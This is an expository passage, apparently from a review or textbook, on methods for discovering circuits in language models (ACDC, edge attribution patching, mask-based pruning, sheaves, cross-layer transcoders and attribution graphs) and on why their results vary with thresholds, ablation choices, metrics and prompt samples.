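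*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that automates the patching experiments researchers had been doing by hand. The user supplies prompts that produce a behaviour, corrupted prompts that don't, and a threshold τ. For example, GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. The corrupted prompts use a year ending in 01, which rules out almost no completions.

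ACDC starts with the whole graph, H, and works backwards from the output. At each node it takes the incoming edges one at a time and replaces what the edge carries with its value on the corrupted prompt. It deletes the edge permanently if

KL(M, H without the edge) − KL(M, H) < τ

where KL(M, H) is the KL divergence between the predictions of the full model M and those of H. On the year task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier manual work had found all 68.

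The threshold limits the harm from each deletion but not the total. Bayat Makou and colleagues used ACDC to find circuits for copying a word from an earlier part of the prompt. For Pythia-410M they set the threshold τ to 0.00025, but the finished circuit had a KL divergence of 0.29, more than a thousand times as large, presumably because tens of thousands of deletions each added a little. The order in which ACDC tests edges is also a free choice, and it determines which of two redundant edges ACDC keeps. Conmy and colleagues report one case where the order affected their results.

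ACDC has to rerun the model for every edge. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass:

score = (corrupted activation − clean activation) × gradient of the metric

The gradient is the rate at which the metric, such as the logit difference, changes with the activation. The estimate can be badly wrong when the metric doesn't change linearly with the activation. Suppose the metric rises one-for-one with an activation until the activation reaches 1, then stays flat. If the activation is 2 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one, replacing the clean value with the corrupted value lowers the metric by 1. But the gradient at 2 is zero, so EAP gives the edge a score of zero.

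EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients) averages the gradient at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. In this example the average is ½, which gives the correct effect magnitude of 1. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which introduced EAP-IG, also tested a simpler method that averages the gradient at only the two endpoints. EAP-IG outperformed this method on only one of six tasks.

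Researchers then average each edge's scores over the prompts and keep the n edges with the largest absolute averages. They choose the type of average, the number of gradient points and the value of n. The top n edges often include some attached to nodes with no connection to the input or output side of the circuit, so *Have Faith in Faithfulness* also proposes a greedy selection that avoids such nodes.

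Edge Pruning, which Bhaskar and colleagues introduced in 2024, turns the search into a training problem. As Chen and colleagues describe it, each edge has a mask that is either on or off, and edges that are off carry corrupted or average activations. The model's own weights stay fixed while training looks for a small set of edges that preserves the behaviour. A related method, DiscoGP, minimises

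loss = failure to reproduce the behaviour + λ × average probability that an edge is on

plus a term for completeness. The penalty λ determines how much an edge must contribute to justify keeping it. Because training adjusts all the masks together, it can take account of interactions that a separate score for each edge would miss. But the user still has to choose λ.

### Scores without a gap

To see why the cutoff matters, suppose a model has 1,000 edges whose effects add up, and the kth most important edge has importance 1/k. A second model has 50 equally important edges and 950 that contribute nothing.

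| Share of total importance kept | Edges needed if importance is 1/k | Edges needed if 50 edges matter equally |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 | 25 |
| 90% | 473 | 45 |
| 99% | 928 | 50 |

The second model has a natural boundary at 50 edges, but the first has none, since its 473rd edge is only 0.2% more important than its 474th. Changing the algorithm wouldn't give it one. Because the edges' effects are additive, a threshold just below 1/24, a limit of 24 edges and a suitable penalty per edge would all produce the same circuit.

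The circuits in Pythia look more like the first model. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried a series of thresholds, each about 2.5 times the next. Moving one step from their chosen threshold changed the circuit's size by a factor of about two to three. If importance falls as 1/k, the number of edges above a threshold τ is about 1/τ, so one step would change the size by a factor of 2.5. With a sharp boundary, most steps would leave the circuit unchanged. There was also no sign of a sharp boundary in Turner and colleagues' tiny model, whose loss rose gradually as they removed more of its virtual weights.

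### What the excluded parts carry

A circuit's faithfulness depends on how researchers test it, even when the list of edges is fixed. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices in designing an ablation, including the units, the replacement values and the token positions. No two of the seven earlier studies it compares used the same combination.

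They then retested the IOI circuit. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads, treating each token position separately, and the circuit had scored 87%. Ablating edges instead gave substantially higher scores. With separate token positions, the median was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit's output favoured the right name more strongly than the full model's did. Replacing ablated activations with ones from other prompts gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, and calculating the averages from more prompts raised the score. Ablating at every position also lowered the score. Some combinations of these choices scored below zero, which means the circuit's output favoured the wrong name.

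The high edge-level scores are awkward because Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges, so ablating edges tests their claim more closely. However, finer units don't always raise the score. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested a core of edges that appeared in all the circuits they compared. Accuracy was 22 to 85 percentage points higher when they kept every outgoing connection of each component in the core than when they kept only the selected edges, so much of the accuracy depended on connections the algorithm had not selected.

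Different replacement values also define different tasks. Miller and colleagues used tiny transformers built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a known program into a network's weights. One of these transformers calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One of its edges supplies each character's position, and these positions are the same on every prompt. Replacing that edge's activation with one from another prompt therefore changes nothing, while replacing it with zero removes information the program needs. As a result, the edge belongs to the circuit under zero ablation but not when the replacement comes from another prompt.

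This explains an apparent failure of ACDC. Conmy and colleagues searched for the Tracr circuits using swapped-in activations but compared the results with circuits that were correct under zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues used swapped-in activations for both the search and the reference circuits, ACDC and two other algorithms recovered the circuits perfectly.

The indirect object identification (IOI) task has the same ambiguity. Under zero ablation, the circuit must include whatever components the model uses to determine that a name should come next. Wang and colleagues instead replace activations with averages that preserve this information, so their test covers only how the model chooses between names. Neither test is wrong, but researchers need to say which task they mean.

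The difference can be very large. In the three largest Pythia models, Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits gave the right answer 88% to 96% of the time with swapped-in activations, but were near chance with zeros. They had also used swapped-in activations to find the circuits, which favoured that test.

### What counts as the same behaviour

The metric can determine which parts a search finds. When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on IOI using the logit difference, it missed the negative name movers, because deleting them improves that metric. Even with KL divergence, which penalises any change in the predictions, ACDC found these heads only at very small thresholds.

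A circuit's score also depends on how researchers average the metric. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 2. The averages are equal, so the circuit scores 100%, even though it matches the model on neither prompt. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found the same pattern in the IOI circuit, where averaging the percentages gave substantially higher scores and some prompts scored tens of thousands of percent.

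Such extreme scores can come from small absolute errors. If the full model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 1, the circuit scores 10,000%, although the two differ by only 0.99. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that extreme scores on individual prompts mostly arise this way, when the model's own behaviour is weak. This makes the outliers less worrying, but an average is still misleading when large errors in opposite directions cancel.

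### Resampling the prompts

Changing the prompts used for a task can also move the boundary. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample. They measured each edge's exact effect on individual prompts in GPT-2 small. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean, and for EAP scores it often exceeded the mean.

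Averaging over more prompts reduces this noise. In the example with importance 1/k, if each edge's standard deviation across prompts equals its mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10% of the mean. About 95 edges have importances within 10% of the 473rd edge's, so noise could put many of them on either side of that cutoff.

To measure the effect on whole circuits, Méloux and colleagues bootstrapped 100 datasets, drawing prompts with replacement from the original set, and ran EAP-IG on each. They did this for three tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The average overlap between two circuits was 0.561, so two circuits of equal size would share about 72% of their edges. The Llama circuits varied more than those from GPT-2 small.

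Changing the settings could have a larger effect than changing the data. For the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one version of EAP-IG found 28 edges and another found 10. The reported overlap of 0.086 means the two circuits shared only three edges, yet they disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts. Li and Subramani compared EAP-IG with RelP and found that the choice of scoring method matters too.

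The evidence is limited, though, because the bootstrapped circuits gave a different answer from the full model on an average of 44% of prompts. On the other two tasks in the instruction-tuned model, circuits of 3 to 25 edges disagreed with the full model about 70% to 80% of the time. Such circuits are probably too small to perform the task, and larger, more faithful ones might be more stable. New datasets from the same generators also gave a much higher average overlap, 0.790, which is puzzling because a new dataset of the same size should disturb the scores about as much as a bootstrap sample. The difference may come from the datasets' sizes or from which tasks each average covers.

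Some of the instability comes from EAP-IG itself. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in an activation by its average gradient, which gives every step between the two inputs equal weight even if the activation hardly changes in some steps. Wu and colleagues' alternative, CEAP, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change during that step and adds up the results:

score = Σ gradient at step k × change in activation during step k

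Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 0.1 in the first half of the path, where the gradient is 4, and from 0.1 to 1 in the second half, where the gradient is 1. The true effect is 0.4 + 0.9 = 1.3, which CEAP gives exactly. EAP-IG multiplies the total change in activation, 1, by the average gradient along the path, 2.5, and gives 2.5. It would rank this edge above one with a constant gradient and a true effect of 2. Wu and colleagues prove that when several branches add up, CEAP always ranks them by their true effects, while EAP-IG sometimes doesn't.

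Tests of both methods used four GPT-2 and Pythia models and samples of 1,000 prompts from sets of about 10,000. CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and were comparably faithful. Better scores can therefore reduce the instability, but can't remove differences between prompts or create a gap where there is none.

The problem also affects methods that don't use gradients. When Bayat Makou and colleagues ran ACDC on separate samples from the same group of words, the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.795 in their smallest model but only 0.385 in the largest.

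### Tests and benchmarks

A simple way to check a circuit is to compare it with random edge sets of the same size. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 circuits with 100 random sets, and every circuit outperformed all 100. A circuit no better than the random sets would do this with a probability of only 1 in 101. But adding 50 useless edges to a good circuit would hardly change the result, so passing the test is weak evidence of where the circuit ends.

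Claudia Shi and colleagues developed more formal hypothesis tests for circuits in 2024. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, many published circuits fail strict tests of both sufficiency and necessity. Méloux and colleagues note that these tests judge the faithfulness of one fixed circuit. A circuit could pass even if another sample of prompts would have produced a rather different circuit.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues published in 2025, compares circuit discovery methods. EAP-IG with interpolated inputs had the best average performance, and other gradient-based scores were competitive. That ranking doesn't hold for every task. On word copying in the four larger Pythia models, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, compared with 79% to 99% for ACDC circuits of the same size. EAP-IG needed two to five times as many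 edges as ACDC to recover half the accuracy. Chen and colleagues report that DiscoGP's own developers claim it has the best results overall.

For an ordinary language model, nobody knows the correct circuit, so the benchmark gives higher scores to circuits that perform well with few parts. Ground truth exists only in models that researchers build to contain a known mechanism, as with Tracr. Researchers can use these models to test whether an algorithm misses necessary edges or adds irrelevant ones, but not whether a trained language model has a single correct circuit or a sharp boundary, because the constructed models were designed to have both. Circuits that researchers traced by hand are also unreliable as ground truth. Conmy and colleagues warn that the ones they used probably contain unnecessary edges and omit important ones.

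### Reporting the whole curve

One reply to these problems is that a circuit doesn't need a sharp boundary. Miller and colleagues cite the view that faithfulness is a matter of degree, since any explanation simplifies the model. On this view, researchers should report how faithfulness changes as the circuit grows instead of defending one cutoff. Conmy and colleagues did this for a repeated-text task by plotting KL divergence against the number of edges. Bayat Makou and colleagues used a similar curve to choose the threshold τ, considering only values for which no alternative gave a circuit both smaller and more faithful.

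The full curve is a good answer to the question of circuit size. In the invented example, the two models need almost the same number of edges to keep 50% of the total importance, but their full curves show that only one has a natural boundary. Curves also allow a fair comparison between algorithms that produce circuits of different sizes.

A curve over circuit sizes still depends on the choice of prompts, replacement values and metric, and two samples of prompts could give almost identical curves with different edges. The smaller circuits on a curve are also not always contained in the larger ones. The top 24 edges from one EAP-IG ranking are always among the top 473, but ACDC may remove an edge at a low threshold that it keeps at a higher one, because each deletion affects later tests.

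Researchers can make the curve more informative by also reporting how often each edge appears across resampled datasets. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap across at least 100 bootstrap samples is above 0.8. Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the edges that appeared in at least two of their three runs, which raised accuracy by about five percentage points. An edge that appears only occasionally may be noise or part of another route to the same answer.

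## Different circuits found for the same behaviour

Two searches can return different edges because of noise, or because the model has several ways to reach the same answer. The surest way to tell these two causes apart would be to list every circuit that passes the tests, which is possible for a very small network but not for a language model.

### Eighty-five circuits for one logic gate

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small MLPs to compute logic gates and searched them exhaustively for circuits. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each of its subgraphs with the rest of the network deleted, and 85 computed XOR perfectly.

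Even after researchers identify the neurons in a circuit, they can interpret what those neurons compute in different ways. Suppose a neuron outputs 0 if both inputs are 0, 1 if one of them is 1, and 2 if both are. An analyst who counts any output above 0 as true will call it an OR gate, and one who counts only 2 as true will call it an AND gate. Méloux and colleagues counted the sets of labels that stayed consistent from layer to layer and found an average of about 536 per circuit.

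They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms that build XOR from simpler gates. For each algorithm, they looked for neurons that responded to interventions exactly as its gates should. They found matches for both, with a total of 159 possible ways to assign the gates to neurons.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had only one. Training a network on up to four gates at once reduced this number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

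These counts overstate the disagreement, because they treat a working circuit with a harmless extra edge as a separate circuit. But the two XOR algorithms are different explanations, and both passed a strict causal test. Since every weight in these networks is known, the ambiguity comes from the tests, which more than one summary of the computation can pass.

### Two sheaves for one task

Chen and colleagues looked for the same ambiguity in GPT-2 small, working mainly with sheaves. A sheaf is a subgraph that contributes to a behaviour in the full model and can also produce it with every other edge set to zero. Ordinary circuit tests often allow the excluded edges to carry nonzero values.

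Their search extends DiscoGP, which trains an on/off mask for each edge. After finding one sheaf, R, they search again with an additional term in the loss:

overlap penalty = (1/|E|) Σ pₑ, summed over the edges e in R

Here |E| is the number of edges in the whole graph, and pₑ is the probability that the new mask keeps edge e. The other terms still reward accuracy, sparsity and completeness. In this method, completeness means that the model should fail once the sheaf is removed.

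For IOI, the search found two sheaves, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt, but they shared only 96 edges, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 of the model's roughly 32,500 edges. On eight other sets of prompts, mostly about grammar, pairs of sheaves overlapped by 5% to 11% and scored between 91% and 100%.

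The low overlap depends partly on the penalty. The results of two IOI searches that differed only in their random seeds overlapped by 18.5%, around ten times the overlap expected by chance. The two sheaves also differ more in their connections than in their nodes, which overlap by 64%. Since each sheaf uses about 70% of all nodes, chance would give a node overlap of about 54%.

How much circuits for the same behaviour can differ also depends on how strictly the behaviour is defined. A sheaf gets an IOI prompt right if it makes the right name more probable than the other name, regardless of the probabilities it gives the rest of the vocabulary. When Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning with a loss based only on the task, the least similar pair of IOI circuits overlapped by 6.4%. When the circuits had to match the full model's whole output distribution, the lowest overlap was 34%.

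### What twenty sheaves have in common

Chen and colleagues then repeated the search 20 times for each task, in GPT-2 small and in Pythia-160M. The table gives the results for IOI.

| Model and search | Average edges | Average accuracy | Edges in all 20 sheaves | Edges in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, different seeds only | 987 | 99.95% | 20 | 6,560 |
| GPT-2 small, overlap penalty | 929 | 99.6% | 11 | 7,382 |
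| Pythia-160M, different seeds only | 2,303 | 80.1% | 50 | 11,112 |
| Pythia-160M, overlap penalty | 2,215 | 79.6% | 39 | 11,470 |

They interpret the shrinking intersection as evidence against a common core, but requiring an edge to appear in all 20 sheaves is a strict test. An edge with a 90% chance of appearing in each sheaf would appear in all 20 only 12% of the time. If the sheaves were unrelated, we would expect them to have no edges in common, so the 11 edges shared by all 20 in GPT-2 small need an explanation.

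Those 11 edges alone are enough to answer more than 90% of IOI prompts correctly. The other 900 or so edges in a typical sheaf add less than ten percentage points of accuracy, and nearly all the differences between the sheaves are among those edges.

Within the 11 edges, Chen and colleagues found a three-edge sheaf that scores 86.7%:

input → first MLP block → value input of head 7 in layer 10 → output

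They argue that none of these edges is indispensable, because removing any one of them from the full model leaves accuracy at 99.8% or higher. However, removing any two reduces it to about 31%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. The edges form a chain, so removing one should break it as thoroughly as removing two. The second removal must therefore do its damage through other paths that use the same edges.

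They also searched for sheaves without the three edges. They found none that scored above 80% on IOI as a whole, but the search succeeded when they split the prompts into two groups by the order of the names. They conclude that the three edges seem essential only when IOI is treated as a single task.

But dividing the prompts makes the task easier. In one group the right answer is always the first name, as in "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and in the other it is always the second. A circuit could therefore choose a name by its position without detecting which name repeats. When this kind of search is run on the original task, the three edges together still appear indispensable.

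### Finding a mechanism or building one

The only head in the three-edge sheaf is the copy suppression head, which is also in the IOI circuit. This head lowers the correct name's score in the full model, so it is surprising that the sheaf can solve the task.

The wiring suggests an explanation. The sheaf cuts the head's query and key inputs, so the head can't attend selectively and should spread its attention evenly over the prompt. If it lowers the score of every name it attends to, "John", which appears twice, will lose about twice as much as "Mary", which appears once. The sheaf would then get the right answer from how often each name appears, which is not how the full model uses this head.

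This is only an inference, but it would be easy to test with prompts that mention Mary at least as often as John. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues, 2024) had already studied the original IOI circuit with such prompts. Its DoubleIO prompts add a sentence such as "Mary was happy", and its TripleIO prompts add another. The table gives the logit difference, which is positive when the correct name, Mary, has the higher logit.

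| Prompts | Mentions of Mary | Mentions of John | Full model | Original IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 1 | 2 | 3.48 | 3.12 |
| DoubleIO | 2 | 2 | 2.12 | 2.72 |
| TripleIO | 3 | 2 | 1.23 | 3.17 |

The full model still gives the right name a higher probability, though by a smaller margin. If the three-edge sheaf works by counting names, it should do no better than chance on DoubleIO and give the wrong name a higher probability on TripleIO.

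Nainani and colleagues were surprised that the IOI circuit outperformed the full model, and traced this to the way researchers isolate a circuit. The IOI circuit includes the heads that detect repetition, but only at the second "John", where they mattered on the original prompts. Isolating the circuit replaces these heads' activity at the second "Mary" with averages. The isolated circuit therefore carries a signal that "John" repeats but none that "Mary" does, which leads it to the right answer. In the full model, one of the S-inhibition heads divides its attention between the two repeated names.

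Isolating a circuit can therefore create a solution that the full model doesn't use, even when researchers traced the circuit by hand. A search that trains 32,500 masks to produce the right answer has far more ways to create such a solution.

Nainani and colleagues looked for new circuits on the altered prompts, and the circuits they found contained every component of the original. The edges overlapped with the original's by 92% for DoubleIO and 85% for TripleIO, and the additions came from the extra words. This looks much more like one flexible mechanism than a collection of alternatives, though they did not search for circuits that avoid the original one.

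### What removing a sheaf shows

Chen and colleagues also tested each sheaf's complement, the full model without that sheaf's edges. Accuracy fell to 46.2% without the 1,158-edge sheaf and 45.8% without the other, slightly below chance. They count this as evidence that each sheaf is complete. It shows that the model needs something in each sheaf, but the search had selected edges partly to produce this drop in accuracy.

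The same figures are evidence against two independent mechanisms. Removing the smaller sheaf leaves 1,193 of the larger one's 1,289 edges in place. If the larger sheaf were a working alternative in the full model, it should have kept the behaviour going, as the backup name movers do when the main ones are removed.

The failure may have occurred because both sheaves need some of the 96 edges they share. If the shared edges include the three-edge path, removing that path alone is enough to lower accuracy to 31%. Another possible reason is that the larger sheaf works only when the rest of the model is turned off, because activity from other edges interferes with it. In either case, the experiment doesn't support Chen and colleagues' claim that each sheaf independently supports the task during normal operation.

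Running the same search on a network with untrained weights would be a direct control. If it found equally small and accurate sheaves there, its success in GPT-2 would be better evidence of what the search can do than of what GPT-2 had learned. Chen and colleagues' main experiments use only trained models. The search reached only about 80% on IOI in Pythia-160M and failed on the full task when it had to avoid the three edges, so the model's weights do constrain what a mask can produce, but these experiments don't show how tightly.

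### The argument from counting

Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect many circuits. Suppose each edge adds a fixed amount to the logits on each prompt, so that a circuit's effect is the sum of its edges' contributions. A graph with E edges contains "E choose s" different circuits of size s. If no contribution is larger than B, and one rounds the sums to the nearest multiple of δ, the number of distinguishable results is at most

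(⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)ᴰ

where D is the number of logits recorded across all prompts. If there are more circuits than possible results, at least two circuits must have nearly the same effect. With enough circuits, some such pair must also have little overlap. Finally, if the model's top answer leads by a margin γ on every prompt, a change of less than γ/2 in each logit can't alter that answer.

The first difficulty is the assumption that the contributions are additive. This may be reasonable for small changes, but a sheaf sets about 96% of the edges to zero, and later components respond nonlinearly to what they receive.

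Even if the contributions do add up, the counting argument shows only that two circuits resemble each other, and both could still be useless. The conclusion that they are faithful rests on the theorem's separate assumption that each circuit's logits are close to the full model's.

The counting argument also stops guaranteeing a match once there are enough prompts. In the simplified graph that the proof uses, GPT-2 small has 12 × 13 = 156 edges, which form at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. Even if each prompt contributes just one number that can take two rounded values, 156 prompts allow as many results as there are circuits.

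Chen and colleagues attribute the many circuits to superposition, but their proof relies on contributions adding together, not on features sharing directions. It shows that different circuits can be equally faithful if their contributions match and both stay close to the model. Whether a trained language model contains such circuits is still an empirical question.

### Many lists of edges, one computation

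Bayat Makou and colleagues reach a nearly opposite conclusion in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, although Jingcheng Niu is an author of both papers. They kept the task fixed and varied how common the words were. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten other words, and then the first five again, and the model has to continue with the target. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt come from a single frequency band, based on how often words occur in the Pythia models' training data. The fifth condition mixes the four bands.

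ACDC was run three times for each condition in five models. Circuits for different word-frequency bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from repeated runs on the same band. The gap was at most 0.032 but statistically reliable. In the four larger models, circuits were also larger for rarer words. A researcher who compared only the edges could conclude that the models copy rare and common words differently.

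To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges found in all five conditions and added the edges found for only one band. They measured

transfer efficiency = average accuracy gain on the other bands / accuracy gain on the edges' own band

The added edges improved accuracy on other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own, a ratio that would be low if the edges were specialised. In Pythia-1.4B, they raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and 73.3 on the others, while the same number of random edges added about one point. The supposedly specialised edges were also unstable, with only 1% to 2% appearing in all three runs, compared with 57% to 82% of the edges common to every condition.

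In the four larger models, edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough by themselves to close at least 99% of the accuracy gap between the strict common core and the full circuits. The strict core was rich in previous token heads and, in the three largest models, induction heads. These two types of head together form the known mechanism for copying a sequence.

With only its own edges, the strict core was 12% to 62% accurate, depending on the model. The coarser test, which keeps every edge leaving the same components, gives much higher scores and hides the fact that different sets of edges can complete the circuit.

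The differences between bands mostly did not appear in the functional tests. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results, with transfer efficiencies of 94% to 99% in the matched bands. In one model, however, circuits had a small but significant advantage of 1.9 percentage points on their own band.

### Whether the tests can count mechanisms

This is good evidence that the models don't have a separate copying mechanism for each frequency band, but weaker evidence that they have only one mechanism. Suppose a model had two general copying mechanisms, and ACDC tended to find one when run on rare words and the other when run on common words. Each mechanism would still work in every band, so the circuits would transfer well.

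Bayat Makou and colleagues checked whether their tests could detect separate mechanisms. They trained small transformers on a task in which one cue required copying a word from the prompt and another required recalling a memorised answer. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. Circuits for different rules overlapped by only 0.211, and edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. But this lack of transfer is unsurprising, because the two rules give different answers to the same question. A model with two mechanisms that produce the same answer would be a harder and more relevant test.

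They also swapped the residual stream at the final position between prompts from different bands. In the four larger models, the output followed the donor prompt at least 94% of the time, and it hardly mattered whether the two prompts came from the same band. But the swaps worked best late in the models, about 80% to 96% of the way through. The stream may already contain the answer by then, in which case the swap would succeed however the model had computed it.

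Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish between unstable searches, several small subgraphs that perform the same function, and several independent pathways in the model itself. Their results directly support the first two. They say researchers would have to ablate several circuits to establish the third. They did not test methods that optimise masks, which produced Chen and colleagues' most dissimilar sheaves.

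### What would settle the dispute

Finding several masks that solve a task is not enough to show that a model has several mechanisms for it. Removing the edges private to one sheaf, while keeping the edges it shares with the other, should preserve the behaviour, and removing both sheaves' private edges should destroy it. The activations inside each sheaf should also resemble the activations at the same places in the full model. An untrained network should not yield equally good sheaves.

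To show that there is only one mechanism, researchers would have to explain why the sheaves overlap by only 4%. They could find the signal in each sheaf that indicates which name repeats, then test whether the signal from one works in the other. The transfer tests would also be more convincing if they could detect two routes to the same answer in a model built to have both.

Some uses of circuits don't require a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics describe the same physical systems in different terms and make identical predictions. On this view, a researcher could accept any of several circuits that correctly predict what the model will do and how it will respond to interventions. But 100% accuracy on the prompts used to find a sheaf doesn't show that the sheaf can make these predictions. If the three-edge sheaf does count names, it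 will fail on DoubleIO prompts that GPT-2 usually gets right, so it would predict the model's behaviour poorly even if no other sheaf existed.

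## Feature dictionaries and graphs for single prompts

The circuits in these disputes consist of heads, MLP blocks and the edges between them, and each of these parts can contribute to many behaviours. Researchers most often address this by replacing the MLP blocks with a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then trace how those features affect each other while the model processes a single prompt.

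### What each dictionary reconstructs

A sparse autoencoder takes the activation vector h from one place in the model, converts it into feature activations f, and uses them to rebuild the same vector:

f = ReLU(W_enc h + b)

ĥ = W_dec f

The columns of W_dec are the dictionary's feature directions. Training minimises the squared error between h and ĥ plus a penalty on active features. The dictionary describes what a vector contains, but not how the model computes with it. Each neuron in the next MLP block applies its nonlinear function to a mixture of features, so the effect of one feature depends on which others are active.

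A transcoder reads the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output, so its features can replace the neurons. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) showed that circuits made of these features separate neatly into a part that depends on the input and a part that doesn't. For a direct connection between two features, the input-dependent part is the first feature's activation, and the other part is the virtual weight from the first feature to the second.

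A cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to later layers as well as their own, predicts the outputs of all the MLP blocks together. If a(k) is the list of feature activations at layer k, the predicted output at layer ℓ is

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(k→ℓ) a(k), summed over all layers k up to ℓ

Cross-layer transcoders shorten circuits, because models often amplify the same signal over several layers. On the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer transcoder represented that whole path with features in layer 1.

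Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features for their 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The largest averaged 88 and 235 active features per token, respectively, with reconstruction errors of about 11.5% and 21.7%. When the 10 million features replaced every MLP block in the 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. The test used only prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excluded the easiest predictions. Errors also build up, because a mistake in one layer changes the inputs to all later layers. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations* (2026) reports a similar pattern in an image model, which performed almost normally when transcoders replaced only late layers but got worse when they replaced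 all layers.

### From a prompt to a graph

A replacement that changes half of these answers is a poor basis for explaining the model, so Ameisen and colleagues build one specific to a single prompt. They run the original model and record every head's attention pattern and the number by which each normalisation step divides the residual stream. They hold both fixed and replace the MLP outputs with the transcoder's reconstructions. They then add back the reconstruction error at each layer and token position as a constant vector, so the outputs match the original exactly. The only nonlinear steps left are the thresholds above which features turn on.

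The nodes of the resulting attribution graph are the prompt's tokens, the active features at each position, the likely next tokens, and the missing parts of the reconstructions, called error nodes. The edge from a source s to a target t is

edge = aₛ × wₛₜ

where aₛ is the activation of the source and wₛₜ is its total direct weight to the target, through the residual stream and through attention heads with their patterns held fixed. A feature's incoming edges add up to its input. Error nodes have no incoming edges, so an analyst who traces a path back to one can go no further.

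An invented example shows how much an edge depends on the prompt. The target feature raises the scores of sports names. One prompt is about a basketball player, and the other is about the same player's tax bill.

| Source | First prompt: activation × weight | Edge | Second prompt: activation × weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "athlete" feature | 4 × 0.5 | 2.0 | 4 × 0.5 | 2.0 |
| "tax law" feature | 0 × 3 | 0 | 1 × 3 | 3.0 |
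| "sport" feature at an earlier word, through a head | 5 × 0.2 | 1.0 | 5 × 0.05 | 0.25 |
| error node | | 0.2 | | −0.1 |
| Total input | | 3.2 | | 5.15 |

The "tax law" feature has by far the largest weight, perhaps only because its direction happens to overlap with the one the target reads. It is inactive on the first prompt, so its edge is zero and drops out of the graph. On the second prompt, its edge is the strongest. The "sport" feature is equally active on both prompts, but the head's attention to it is a quarter as strong on the second. Although the first graph is accurate, an analyst could not use it to predict the second.

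Full graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts, so Ameisen and colleagues prune them. They take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. If a feature then supplies 60% of another feature's input, and that one supplies half of the output's input, the first has an influence of 0.3 along this path. If A is the matrix of rescaled edges, the influence along all paths is

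B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

By default, they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output, then the edges responsible for about 98% of what remains. This leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. They call these thresholds arbitrary. For one prompt about an acronym, the default graph had 55 nodes, while a threshold of 95% kept 236. Better units therefore don't give a circuit a natural boundary.

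### Checking graphs by intervention

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so researchers have to test it on the original model. For "36+59=", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku contains one path that computes the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, as expected if the paths are separate. The wrong last digit, 8, is what 9 + 9 would give, but suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 produced 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest.

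The way the graph is built nearly guarantees some of this agreement. With attention held fixed, changing a feature affects its direct neighbors through the same linear weights that define the edges, so only the effects further along the path really test the graph. The interventions were also strong. Ameisen and colleagues usually reversed the sign of a feature's activation, because setting it to zero often had too little effect, and they generally chose the range of layers where the intervention had the most impact.

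More systematic tests gave mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and found a rank correlation of 0.72 between the graphs' estimates of one feature's influence on another and the measured effect. They also perturbed the replacement model and the original model in the same way and compared the resulting changes in activations. These changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The graphs are therefore fairly reliable for nearby effects but less so for long chains of effects.

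### How much ends in error nodes

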